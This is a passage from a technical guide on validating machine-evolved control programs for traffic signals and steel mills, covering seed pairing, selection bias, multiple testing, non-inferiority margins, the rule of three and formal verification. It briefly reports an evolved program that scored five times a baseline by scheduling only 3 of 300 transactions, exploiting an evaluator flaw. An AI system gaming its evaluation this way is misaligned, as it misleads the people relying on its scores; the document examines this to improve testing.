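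The bus program never reads the variables that describe buses, so it can't determine which phase a bus needs. Lei and colleagues nevertheless describe it as extending the green for approaching buses. In the bus scenarios, delay per person was 9.8 and 11.5 seconds under SignalClaw, compared with 38.7 and 45.2 seconds under max-pressure control. A validator could find the source of this gain by running the normal program in place of the bus program.

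In the breakdown scenario, SignalClaw had the lowest average delay, at 10.8 seconds compared with 11.5 for π-Light. The incident program can explain only a little of this result, because the breakdown lasts 300 seconds and the detector waits 120, so the program has only about three minutes of the hour to respond.

This detector also shows why combinations matter. It attributes a stop to the signal only if the vehicle is within 50 metres of a red light, so a car further back in a long queue would count as a breakdown after two minutes. The incident program then favours moving vehicles, giving 20 points to four moving cars and none to 20 stationary ones. Very heavy traffic could therefore trigger a false alarm that makes the longest queue wait longer. Average delays in the SignalClaw tests were too short for this to happen often, and none of the scenarios used extreme demand.

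In the scenario that combines ambulances with a breakdown, ambulance delay was 18.5 seconds under the dispatcher, compared with 55.3 under max-pressure control. This is useful evidence that the dispatcher can handle two events together, but the scenario covers only one of the six possible pairs of the four event types. Lei and colleagues list emergencies with buses, and incidents with congestion, among the combinations still to test.

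They also ran only one search for each program, on one grid, and assumed perfect detection. They put the delay in detecting a real ambulance by GPS at 5 to 15 seconds. Their simulated ambulances travel at 20 metres per second, so one covers the 200-metre detection zone in 10 seconds if nothing slows it down. With a delay of more than 10 seconds, it would reach the junction before the dispatcher detected it.

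## Testing whether an improvement is real

A new program can beat the old controller in a test because it handles traffic better, or because the test happened to suit it. In Gu and colleagues' Jinan tests, small shifts in departure times made max-pressure control's average travel time vary with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds. The default program in *EvoSignal* beat max-pressure control by 3.8 seconds in a single run on its Jinan search scenario. The lead may be real, but part of it could be due to the particular departure times in that scenario.

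### What varies, and which claim it affects

| What changes | How to measure it | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Random events, such as exact departure times and driver behaviour | Rerun one scenario with new random seeds | The new program beats the old one in this scenario |
| The scenario, such as demand, weather or road layout | Test on many held-out scenarios | The gain will carry over to other days or junctions |
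| The search run, since a repeated search returns a different program | Repeat the whole search | This search method tends to produce good programs |

A city that plans a new search for each of its 200 junctions needs to know how often the search succeeds, but an agency judging one finished program does not, because the code is already fixed.

Measuring one kind of variation gives no information about the others. *EvoSignal* ran each fixed program once per scenario, so the ± figures in its traffic results measure differences between programs from separate search runs, not the effect of random events. Lei and colleagues tested every controller with five random seeds in each scenario, but ran only one search for each SignalClaw program.

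Running more seeds also does little to show how a program would perform in other hours of traffic. In the four main scenarios that its search did not use, the default EvoSignal program cut travel time by 1.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 5.7 percent compared with max-pressure control. If those scenarios were a random sample of traffic conditions, the average gain would be 3.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.1 percent. For waiting time, the average gain would be 33 percent, with an interval from 3 to 63 percent. The evidence that the program shortens waits in other conditions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shortens trips. Running a hundred seeds per scenario would measure each of the four gains more precisely, but the intervals would stay wide because the gains differ between scenarios. Narrowing them much would require more scenarios.

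### Comparing two controllers on the same seeds

Some simulated hours are harder than others for any controller. If both controllers face the same hours, the tester can subtract one result from the other and remove most of that variation. Here is an invented example, with average delay in seconds:

| Random seed | Current controller | New program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
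| 2 | 55 | 54 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| 4 | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| 5 | 65 | 61 | 4 |
| Mean | 62.0 | 59.6 | 2.4 |

The five reductions have a standard deviation s of 1.52 seconds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true reduction is

mean ± t × s/√n = 2.4 ± 2.776 × 1.52/√5 = 2.4 ± 1.9

or 0.5 to 4.3 seconds. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and depends on the number of seeds. The interval lies entirely above zero, so the new program probably is better in this scenario.

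If the tester had run the two controllers on different seeds and got the same ten numbers, the interval would include all the variation between easy and hard hours. It would run from −5.3 to 10.1 seconds, and the tester could not say which controller was better.

The same arithmetic gives the number of seeds. First the team decides on the smallest gain worth detecting, δ. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent two-sided test, the number of paired seeds is roughly

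n = 7.84 × s²/δ²

With s = 1.52 and δ = 1 second, this gives 18 seeds, or about 20 after a small correction for estimating s. Without pairing, the team would need about 430 seeds for each controller.

Five seeds give only a rough estimate of s. The true value could be almost three times the estimate, which would multiply the required number of seeds by eight. With 20 pilot seeds, the true value is unlikely to be more than about one and a half times the estimate.

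Running two controllers with the same seed doesn't always give them the same traffic. If a simulator draws random numbers as it goes, one early change of phase can alter every later draw. It is safer to generate the departures, routes and driver types in advance and give both controllers the same file. Repeated runs of one file in CityFlow may not vary at all, so the tester has to make new versions of the file, as Gu and colleagues did.

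A validation report should include the result for each seed as well as the averages. Lei and colleagues report an average delay of 10.8 seconds for SignalClaw in the breakdown scenario and 11.5 seconds for π-Light, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 over five seeds. They give a p-value of 0.048. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the controllers were equally good. They used Welch's test, which compares two unpaired groups whose spreads may differ, but applying it to the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.25. For the neural controller in the same scenario, they report 0.015, but the same calculation gives about 0.15. If every controller ran on the same five seeds, a paired test might still find a difference, but that test requires the result for each seed.

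### The best of many scores is partly luck

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky programs. If 200 programs are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will be, on average, about 2.75 standard deviations too high.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that also covers programs of differing quality. Let e be the standard deviation of the measurement error and s the standard deviation of true quality between programs. On average, the winner's score overstates its quality by

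(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

Here κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal values, which is 1.03 for 4 programs, 1.77 for 16 and 2.75 for 200. If s and e are both 1 second of travel time, the best-scoring of 200 programs will look 3.9 seconds faster than the average program, but half of that lead is luck. An error that affects every program equally, such as one caused by testing during an unusually easy hour, does not change which one ranks first.

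Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving maths problems. Each search kept a new version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 unseen questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The effect was especially misleading when the search started from instructions that already worked well. In one set of runs with 16 questions, the searches showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on unseen questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A search that starts from a well-tuned signal controller has a similar problem, because few edits are likely to help. Traffic scores average over thousands of vehicles, so they are probably less noisy than scores on 16 questions, but gains over a good controller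 can be as small as 1 or 2 percent.

Testing the starting and final versions on 64 questions held out from the search removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. None of the stricter rules for accepting edits that Hu and Tang tested over whole searches gave better final results than simply keeping the higher-scoring version.

The equivalent for a signal program is to run the finalists on the selection scenarios with fresh seeds, then run the chosen program and the baselines on the final-test scenarios with another fresh set. The estimated gain should come only from the final-test results.

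Fresh seeds remove luck from random events, and held-out scenarios remove any advantage from fitting a particular hour. The final test needs its own seeds because choosing among the finalists is another selection. If ten finalists were equally good, the winner would still score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. In finance, trying enough trading rules on old prices will always turn up one that looks profitable. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves trading systems, also tracks performance on data outside the search in every experiment.

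Another option is to repeat the split between selection data and test data many times. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares this with a single split. Different programs may win on different splits, so the average test score measures the selection procedure, not any single program, and an agency about to install one program still needs to test that program.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how retesting can change a comparison. The researchers had several methods design programs that use a language model to answer competition maths questions. A simple baseline, which asked for 50 independent programs and kept the best, appeared to beat ShinkaEvolve. When the researchers evaluated the winning programs ten times instead of three, the scores fell and the difference disappeared. ShinkaEvolve's program had a 49 percent chance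 of beating the baseline's in a single run.

Testing every candidate more thoroughly would take a lot of computation. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a quick test for all candidates and a longer one for the best 20 percent, which they estimate takes half as much computation as giving every candidate the longer test. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of testing as results come in. In one version, all candidates run on the same few problems, a statistical test drops the clearly inferior ones, and the rest move on to more problems. Both approaches save simulation time and make it less likely that a candidate wins by luck. The winner is still chosen by its test results, so it needs the fresh test too.

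Selection bias seems to have been small for the default program in *EvoSignal*. Three search runs with the same settings produced three programs, and the developers chose the one with the highest score on the search scenario. Its waiting time there was 1.3 seconds below the average for the three. If that lead had been luck, it should have largely vanished in other scenarios, but the chosen program also beat the average in the other four main scenarios, by 1.4, 1.1, 0.3 and 3.1 seconds.

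### What EvoSignal's repeated searches establish

*EvoSignal* also claims that its search method finds better programs, more consistently, than two general-purpose systems. Whether this claim holds depends on how much the results vary between search runs. The table gives the final scores from three runs of each method, all on the same search scenario. The p-values compare each method with the complete system, using Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations.

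| Search method | Mean score ± standard deviation | Best run | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.397314 ± 0.000489 | 0.397742 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.395840 ± 0.001751 | 0.397672 | 0.28 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.394427 ± 0.002986 | 0.397484 | 0.23 |
| Without traffic diagnostics | 0.394508 ± 0.002684 | 0.396541 | 0.21 |
| Without the archive of trade-offs | 0.396607 ± 0.000639 | 0.397309 | 0.21 |
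| Without separate modules | 0.393988 ± 0.003230 | 0.397682 | 0.21 |
| Starting from one program instead of 11 | 0.392190 ± 0.005428 | 0.395863 | 0.24 |

For ShinkaEvolve, the calculation is

t = (0.397314 − 0.395840) / √(0.000489²/3 + 0.001751²/3) = 0.001474 / 0.001050 = 1.40

Welch's formula gives 2.3 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information the spreads contain. With so few, t must be about 3.8 to reach the usual 5 percent level. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.0025 to 0.0055, so the data are consistent with either system being better. If the true difference and spreads match these estimates, about a dozen runs of each system would probably detect the difference.

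The complete system has the highest average of the seven methods, but its six comparisons with the others are not independent. They all use the same three runs of the complete system, so if those runs were lucky, it would look better in every comparison. If all seven methods were equally good and equally variable, the complete system would still come first one time in seven.

The claim of greater consistency is also unproven. A standard test for a difference in spread gives p-values of about 0.14 against ShinkaEvolve and 0.05 against OpenEvolve, and it is unreliable if the scores are not normally distributed.

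In *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, Ellis and Castro (2026) analysed more than 760 search runs on three programming problems and found that runs could settle into separate groups with different final scores. When this happens, the average is a score that no run is likely to produce. Something similar may have happened in the searches without separate modules. Their three scores, calculated from the mean, standard deviation and best run, are about 0.3977, 0.3926 and 0.3917. Three runs are too few to tell whether there are two groups.

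The best runs are probably more relevant to an agency than the averages, because it will install one program. The best ShinkaEvolve score is 0.00007 below the best score from the complete system. At those values, a change of about 0.03 seconds in waiting time would make up the difference.

Rankings of search methods can also change with the number of runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three methods 40 times each on five tasks. When the task was to minimize the cost of sending data between clouds, EvoX had the lowest expected score from one run but the highest score when they kept the best of 40. A vendor that runs 40 searches and shows only the best result should therefore say so, and anyone comparing vendors should allow each the same number of runs.

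More searches also give more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. In a transaction-scheduling task, one method's best program scored about five times the baseline. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reran the program and found that it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Excluding programs that left out transactions reduced the method's advantage over independent sampling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. A confidence interval would not have revealed the flaw, because the program would have scored just as well on every rerun.

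### Many measures and many scenarios

A team that compares two programs on three measures in five scenarios makes 15 comparisons. If the new program is no better than the old one and the comparisons are independent, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level. A report that highlights only a significant result found this way will be misleading.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 15 tests a p-value has to be below 0.0033 to count as significant. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real improvements. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

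Lei and colleagues made 15 such comparisons for delays to ambulances and bus passengers without correcting for multiple tests, arguing that they had specified each one in advance. Planning prevents a team from choosing the favourable comparisons afterwards, but each of the 15 tests could still give a false positive. Ten p-values are below 0.001, and the five against the neural controller are 0.008, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.015. Those five would not be significant under Bonferroni's method. Under Holm's method, their limits are 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all 15 results remain significant. A more serious problem, which no statistical correction can fix, is that the other controllers could not detect ambulances or buses.

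Hu and Tang offer a good model for planning. Before their main study, they wrote down five hypotheses, the number of runs and the tests they would use. They paired the runs by seed and used Holm's correction. One hypothesis came from earlier runs with three seeds, in which the searches had lowered accuracy on a banking task (p = 0.20). That result did not replicate with eight new seeds. The average loss was 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight searches lost accuracy.

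A signal team can reduce the problem by naming one main measure in advance, such as average delay per person over the final-test scenarios. It can then treat the other measures of service as secondary and correct for multiple comparisons across them.

Results need no correction for multiple comparisons when a program must pass every test, because one lucky result cannot get it approved. This applies to the travel-time program in *EvoSignal*, which beat all 12 reference controllers on all three measures. The concern is that its narrowest leads were 2.2 seconds of travel time, 3.9 queued vehicles and 1.3 seconds of waiting, all from one run on the scenario used to select it.

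Requiring a program to pass every test can also reject good programs. If a good program has an 80 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all ten is only 11 percent. The team should plan enough seeds to make a good program much more likely to pass each test.

### Showing that safety is no worse

A non-inferiority test of a new program requires evidence that any harm, compared with the existing controller, is smaller than a stated margin. Evaluators often conclude instead that the new program is as safe because they found no significant difference in a safety measure. This is a mistake, because a small test can miss even a large difference.

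Suppose the measure is the longest pedestrian wait in each simulated hour, and the agency will accept an average increase of no more than 3 seconds. The team runs both controllers on the same 20 seeds. The wait rises by 0.8 seconds on average, and the increase has a standard deviation of 4 seconds across seeds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average increase runs from −1.1 to 2.7 seconds, which is entirely below 3, so the program passes.

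If five seeds gave the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −4.2 to 5.8 seconds. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, but with five seeds the program fails the non-inferiority test because the true increase could be well over 3 seconds. The non-inferiority test therefore prevents a team from making a program look safer by testing it less.

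The agency has to set the margin before it sees the results, and should base it on traffic engineering. For example, the margin might depend on how much longer people will wait before they cross on red. The team should also compare each new version with the original controller. If it compares each version only with the previous one, five updates could each add 2.5 seconds and pass, for a total of 12.5 seconds.

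This method suits quantities that vary from hour to hour, such as waiting times or near misses per vehicle served, but not hard constraints. A program that ever shortens a yellow light or gives green to conflicting movements fails, however rarely it does so.

### Failures that never appeared in the tests

A test with no failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If each simulated hour has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

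p = 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If there was one failure, the limit is about 4.7/n.

Suppose that no vehicle waits more than five minutes in any of 300 simulated hours. Longer waits could still occur in as many as 1 percent of hours, or 88 hours a year for a signal that runs continuously. To show that the rate is below one hour a year, the team would need about 26,000 simulated hours without a failure. If each simulated hour took a minute to run, this would take 18 days on one processor core, or about seven hours on 64 cores.

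The trials have to be independent. Running a deterministic program twice on the same traffic file counts as one trial. The 24 consecutive hours of a simulated day are not 24 trials, because a jam at eight o'clock affects traffic at nine. If the team finds a failure and changes the code, the count for the new version starts at zero.

The limit also applies only to the conditions the team sampled. Running 300 seeds of an ordinary Tuesday peak gives no limit on failures in snow or with a dead detector. One of the travel-time programs in *EvoSignal* had very long waits under extreme demand, but its waiting time in the search scenario nearly matched that of a program that coped much better. Running thousands more seeds of the search scenario would probably not have revealed this weakness.

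The rule of three doesn't apply to a pairwise test set or a deliberate search for failures, because neither samples conditions in proportion to how often they occur. To get an upper limit on the failure rate for a whole year, the team has to draw hours at random from a year of records, including those with faults and bad weather. If 300 hours pass without a failure but the sample excludes conditions that make up 2 percent of the year, the limit for the year rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent, because all the excluded hours might fail.

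## Proving and testing properties of the code

Simulated tests show how a program behaves on the inputs tested. For some questions, a computer can analyze the code itself and find an answer that holds for every input in a stated range. For example, an engineer might ask whether any combination of queue lengths could make a signal program return a phase that doesn't exist.

The engineer first has to write the requirement as a precise property. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as two conflicting movements getting green together. A progress property states that something required eventually happens, such as every waiting car getting a green within four minutes.

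Siboni and colleagues built an automatic audit for their steel-rolling controllers. They ran it on 174 evolved programs, 18 from the search that found their best program and 156 from a later series of 15 searches. The audit has five layers: static checks, interval analysis, a list of 11 written properties, proof with a solver, and randomised testing. It takes a median of 0.05 seconds per program, so a team could run it on every candidate during a search.

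### Reading the code and running static checks

A person should still read the winning program. It helps to check the units, thresholds and stored history, and to look for branches that can never run. The best steel program has a branch, labelled "conservative" in a comment, that would split the last cut into two smaller passes. It never runs because an earlier line has already returned an answer in every case the branch covers. An engineer skimming the code could easily believe that the program makes these smaller passes.

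Static checks look for known problems in the code without running it. A script converts the program into a syntax tree, with a node for each assignment, condition and calculation, and searches the tree for suspicious patterns. The steel audit has 29 such checks. They look for file access, forbidden imports, possible divisions by zero, paths that return nothing, and programs that never use an important measurement. One check found a program that kept its state in a global variable, which would make its commands depend on earlier calls.

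About 45 percent of the steel programs had at least one unprotected division. A warning about an unprotected division is a reason to check the line, but it doesn't prove there is a fault. Better-scoring programs had slightly more warnings, probably because they were longer, so a team shouldn't rank programs by their number of warnings.

### Interval analysis

Interval analysis calculates the range of values that each variable could take. If a slab's thickness is between 5 and 110 mm and its target thickness is between 5 and 15 mm, the amount left to remove is between −10 and 105 mm. The tool computes such ranges through every line of the program to check whether an output could leave its permitted range.

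The method is fast but conservative. A slab in these tests is never thinner than its target, so −10 mm can't occur, but the tool doesn't rule it out because it treats the two measurements as independent. For 55 percent of the steel programs, it could not confirm that the requested cut stayed within bounds.

### Proof with an SMT solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and tries either to find values that meet all of them or to prove that none exist. For some lists, it runs out of time before doing either. Siboni and colleagues used Z3, a free solver from Microsoft.

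To prove a property, the engineer asks the solver for a case that breaks it. Suppose a simple rolling program contains these two lines:

```
remaining = thickness - target
cut = min(0.8 * limit, remaining)
```

The safety property is that the cut never exceeds the remaining amount. The solver therefore looks for values with cut > remaining. There are two cases:

- If 0.8 × limit is the smaller number, the cut equals it, so the cut is at most the remaining amount.
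- Otherwise, the cut equals the remaining amount.

Neither case allows cut > remaining, so the property holds for every thickness, target and limit, which no number of tests could establish.

A progress property for the same lines is that the program cuts at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains. The solver now looks for a case where remaining ≥ 1 and cut < 1, and finds one in which the limit is 1 mm, 5 mm remains, and the cut is 0.8 mm. If the engineer adds the condition that the limit is at least 20 mm, the solver proves the property. The proof then applies to the real mill only if its limit is at least 20 mm.

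Some properties compare two situations. To check that a thicker slab never gets a smaller cut, the tool makes two copies of the program's formulas and gives them the same inputs except for thickness. The solver then looks for a case in which the thicker slab gets the smaller cut.

The table shows results for 10 of the 11 properties. It omits the requirement that the same input always gives the same output, which no program failed. "Left to testing" means that the tool either could not translate the relevant code for the solver or always tests that property.

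| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cuts below the target thickness | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the limit on one cut | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never requests a negative cut | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thicker slab never gets a smaller cut | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller crystal grains never shorten the wait between passes | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
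| Higher force never raises rolling speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| The cut responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| The wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| A small change in input causes no jump in output | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

The three safety proofs are less impressive than they sound, because they show only that every cut on the simulator's list of permitted cuts is safe. Every program chooses its cut from that list, but the translator can't follow the choice, so the proofs would hold equally well for a program that chose at random. The protection comes from the fixed code that makes and enforces the list, much as EvoSignal's protection against conflicting greens comes from its four fixed phases.

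The proofs also establish only what computer scientists call partial correctness, because they assume that the program returns an answer. Programs from one of the 15 searches crashed when the limit on a cut was 60 mm, because they read past the end of a list. The audit had considered only limits from 20 to 50 mm, and its proofs don't rule out crashes even within that range.

### Property-based testing

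Property-based testing runs the real code on many generated inputs and checks a stated property after each run. Unlike an ordinary test, it doesn't require the correct answer for each input. For example, the tester can check that a cut is within the limit without knowing the best cut.

The steel audit uses 200 random inputs and seven chosen by hand, such as a slab 0.1 mm above its target and a force reading of −100, the value the simulator supplies before the first pass. These tests can run the array operations and helper functions that the solver can't handle, and they catch crashes.

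They also show that 92 of the 174 evolved programs never changed rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. An engineer would want to know this before relying on such a program to slow the rolling when the load rises, though it isn't necessarily unsafe.

Random tests can miss failures that only rare combinations of inputs trigger. By the rule of three, a program that passes 200 random tests could still fail on up to about 1.5 percent of inputs drawn the same way, and a rare combination can be far less common than that.

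### How the stall passed the audit

The best steel program passed this audit without an error, then stalled on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. A tiny rounding difference made it skip its finishing instruction, so it used a formula meant for gentle passes. That formula removes about 9.5 percent of the slab's thickness, and the resulting cuts were too small for the simulated mill to make.

None of the 11 properties required the program to finish the job. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding one that requires the program to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass. They say it would have flagged the stall.

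The property is right, but the existing tests might have missed the fault. The solver could not analyze how this program chooses its cut, so the property would have been tested on random inputs instead. In the published code, the undersized pass occurs only when the steel's grains are already no larger than the target and the slab is less than about 10 mm thick. A rough calculation from the audit's input ranges suggests that about one random input in 6,000 meets these conditions with at least 1 mm left to remove, so 200 inputs would probably not include one.

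A tester can do better by generating inputs close to each threshold in the code, and by slightly varying states saved from simulated jobs. An even simpler test would have caught the stall by checking complete runs and flagging any pass that left the slab's thickness unchanged.

An earlier clue was that the program violates the property that a thicker slab never gets a smaller cut. With a target of 5 mm, it requests a 2.0 mm pass for a slab 7.00 mm thick, but only 0.7 mm for one 7.05 mm thick. The same skipped instruction causes this violation. The random tests missed it, and an early version of the audit had wrongly reported the property as proved.

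The audit also left out force and torque. In tests, the best program exceeded their limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written controller. Force depends on the steel's temperature and the mill's behaviour as well as on the cut. To prove that it stays within a limit, the team would have to include a model of the mill, and that model could be wrong.

### Testing the audit tool

The false proof came from a translation error. When the tool could not translate an assignment, it kept the variable's old value. For the best program, the solver therefore checked a cut that was always zero. A constant never decreases, so the property seemed to hold.

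The same bug produced false proofs for 63 programs and false counterexamples for 45. Another property, on waiting time and grain size, appeared to hold for all 174 programs because the tool was comparing a fixed formula with itself. After this error was fixed, the tool proved the property for 98 programs. Other errors made 22 safe programs look unsafe.

Siboni and colleagues found these problems when they ran the audit on the whole collection. The corrected tool discards any value it can't translate, so the property has to be tested instead. A team can look for such errors by giving the tool programs with known faults. It can also run the original code on random inputs and compare the outputs with those of the translated formulas. In the case above, the real program would have requested a cut and the translation would have given zero.

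*K-ESBMC* (2026) defines the meaning of ladder diagrams, a graphical language for industrial controllers, in an executable mathematical form. Engineers can use this definition to check whether a verifier translates the diagrams correctly.

### Using several programs instead of one

The proposed remedy for the stall is a portfolio, a small group of programs with different strengths. Before each job, the simulator runs every program in the group and the mill uses the one with the best result. To build the group, Siboni and colleagues started with the best program and repeatedly added the program that most improved results on jobs the group handled badly.

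On the 42 unfamiliar jobs, a portfolio of four programs from the first pool scored 58.7 on average and completed 41 jobs. The best single program from that pool scored 41.8 and completed 37, and the hand-written controller scored 37.2 and completed 40. Four programs from the second pool scored 59.9 and completed all 42.

The improvement varied. On six jobs that changed every condition at once, the first portfolio scored 53.6, about twice the single program's 26.9. The hand-written controller scored higher, at 59.5, so it would have been sensible to include that controller in the portfolio.

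A portfolio of programs avoids a fault in one program only if another does better and the simulator shows it. The portfolio doesn't repair the faulty program, and a mistake in the simulator can affect every choice. This approach suits a steel mill because the operator knows the next slab's dimensions and can simulate the job in under a second. At a junction, the choice would have to be based on a traffic forecast, so a validator would also need to test the forecast and the switching between programs.

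### A property list for a signal controller

A signal team could start with a list like this. The times are examples, and the agency would set its own.

| Property | Kind | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Every command is a permitted phase, even with missing or invalid readings | Safety | Solver proof of the fixed selection code |
| The evolved code cannot change yellow or red clearance times | Safety | Static check |
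| No phase ends before its minimum green or pedestrian clearance time | Safety | Model checking of command sequences |
| Phase changes follow the agency's permitted order | Safety | Model checking |
| Every decision finishes on time and without an error | Safety | Static check for loops, then timed tests |
| Every waiting vehicle gets a green within 4 minutes | Progress | Model checking, or a proof by hand |
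| Every pedestrian request gets a walk signal within 2 minutes | Progress | Model checking |
| A phase with a dead detector still runs every 4 minutes | Progress | Property-based testing with planted faults |
| One extra or missing vehicle does not reverse a clear preference | Consistency | Solver with two copies of the code |

Model checking explores the sequences of states that a program can reach. It suits requirements about waiting because whether a car eventually gets a green depends on more than one command. The time limits also make the progress properties testable. Without the four-minute limit, a violation would mean a car waiting forever, which no finite test can show.

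The travel-time program in *EvoSignal* might not satisfy the last property. When the number of approaching vehicles on the current phase falls from two to one, the program cuts that phase's total priority by 40 percent. A miscount of one vehicle could therefore change which phase runs next.

### How long can one car wait?

*EvoSignal* publishes its formulas, so the four-minute property can be checked by hand. The calculation below compares the default program with the travel-time program evolved on the same hour of Jinan traffic. It is not a result from the study, which doesn't report the longest wait.

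Suppose one car is waiting for a side-street phase and no others are approaching on that street. Two other phases each have 14 cars waiting and 12 approaching at every decision. The fourth phase is empty, the roads beyond the junction are clear, and pressure equals the number of cars waiting. The calculation leaves out the default program's adjustments for crowded approaches and for traffic elsewhere in the network.

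Each program computes a demand term from pressure, waiting cars and approaching cars. For a busy phase, the terms are:

- travel-time program: 14 + 0.7 × 14 + 0.5 × 12 = 29.8
- default program: 14 + 0.8 × 14 + 0.4 × 12 = 30.0

The single car gives its own phase a demand term of 1.7 in the travel-time program and 1.8 in the default. Both programs then add a bonus that depends on A, the number of 30-second decisions since the phase last ran:

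- travel-time program: 0.3 × (A − 10) plus at most 0.1, with a maximum of 8
- default program: 0.8 × (A − 4) × (1 + 0.2 × cars waiting), with no maximum

With one car waiting, the default bonus is 0.96 × (A − 4). Neither bonus can be negative.

| Decisions since the phase last ran | Minutes | Car's phase, travel-time program | Car's phase, default program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.7 | 7.6 |
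| 20 | 10 | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| 34 | 17 | 9.0 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 30 | 9.7 | already served |

In the default program, the car's phase overtakes the busy phases at decision 34, after about 17 minutes. (The program also reduces the priority of whichever phase is currently green, but one of the two busy phases is always waiting and competes on the same terms as the car's phase.)

In the travel-time program, the score of the car's phase can never exceed 9.7, so the car waits for as long as the other demand lasts. The program also adds 4.1 points to the busy phase that is already green, raising its score to 33.9. Fifteen more cars would have to join the waiting car before its phase won. Interval analysis could have pointed to this weakness, since the bonus always lies between 0 and 8 while a busy phase can score far more.

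The assumption of constant demand is pessimistic, because a green normally clears much of a queue and the side-street car would get its turn once traffic on the other phases dropped low enough. But those phases can keep it waiting with scores below 30. In the travel-time program, five waiting and four approaching cars on each would be enough if they were there at every decision. Only simulation or field data can show how often this happens in realistic traffic.

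Restoring the default program's adjustment for crowded approaches makes its result worse. If each busy phase spreads its cars evenly over two approaches, the side-street car waits 47 decisions, or 23.5 minutes. With 20 cars waiting on each of those four approaches, the car waits 126 decisions, or just over an hour. The default program eventually serves the car in all these examples, but never within a four-minute limit.

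The formulas also cover the case where a dead detector reports an empty side street. With busy phases at 30, the default program still gives the side street a green after 42 decisions, or 21 minutes, but the travel-time program may never give it one.

A short rule in the fixed code could guarantee service under either program. At each decision, if any phase has gone six decisions without running, the controller runs the one that has gone longest. One of the four phases ran at the previous decision, so at most two others can run before an overdue phase. Each takes one decision, so no phase goes more than eight decisions, or four minutes, between starts of service. This proof doesn't depend on the evolved code. The rule would occasionally give a green to an empty street, and the team would have to rerun the traffic tests with the rule in place. A runtime guard could apply the same rule.

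### Evidence from industrial-controller code

Researchers have gone further with formal verification of generated code for factory control. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and updates its outputs. Each repetition is called a scan. As in a signal controller, an output can depend on events many scans earlier.

*SemaPLC* (2026) describes Agents4PLC, a system in which language-model agents write code and PLCverif checks it in a loop. PLCverif translates a program and its required properties for a model checker. It comes from the physics laboratory CERN and has been in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026). *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites a case in which feedback from a syntax checker, compiler and model checker raised the success rate of generated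 PLC code from 47 to 72 percent.

Measured success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested programs from eight language models on 301 tasks. About 84 percent compiled, but only 72 percent matched a reference program's outputs on every scan. One faulty program was supposed to shift four stored bits along by one place. It overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value spread to all four, and a reset two scans later hid the mistake.

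Of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final output would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. A signal tester should therefore check every command during a run, because a brief illegal change might not show up in the average delay or in the signal's state at the end of the hour.

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to simulated factory equipment. They adapted four systems that generate and check code, including Agents4PLC, and gave all four the same language model, GPT-5.5. The systems succeeded in 53 to 63 percent of 473 test cases, compared with 61 percent when the model wrote the code directly without checks. The differences from direct generation were within the statistical uncertainty.

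Completed proofs were still associated with better results. Agents4PLC verified its properties for 11 of the 100 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violation. Verification timed out on 69 tasks, where the programs succeeded in only 42 percent of cases and broke a safety rule in 24 percent. The tasks that timed out may have been harder, so the comparison can't show how much verification helped. It does suggest that a team should treat a program whose verification timed out very differently from one whose properties were proved.

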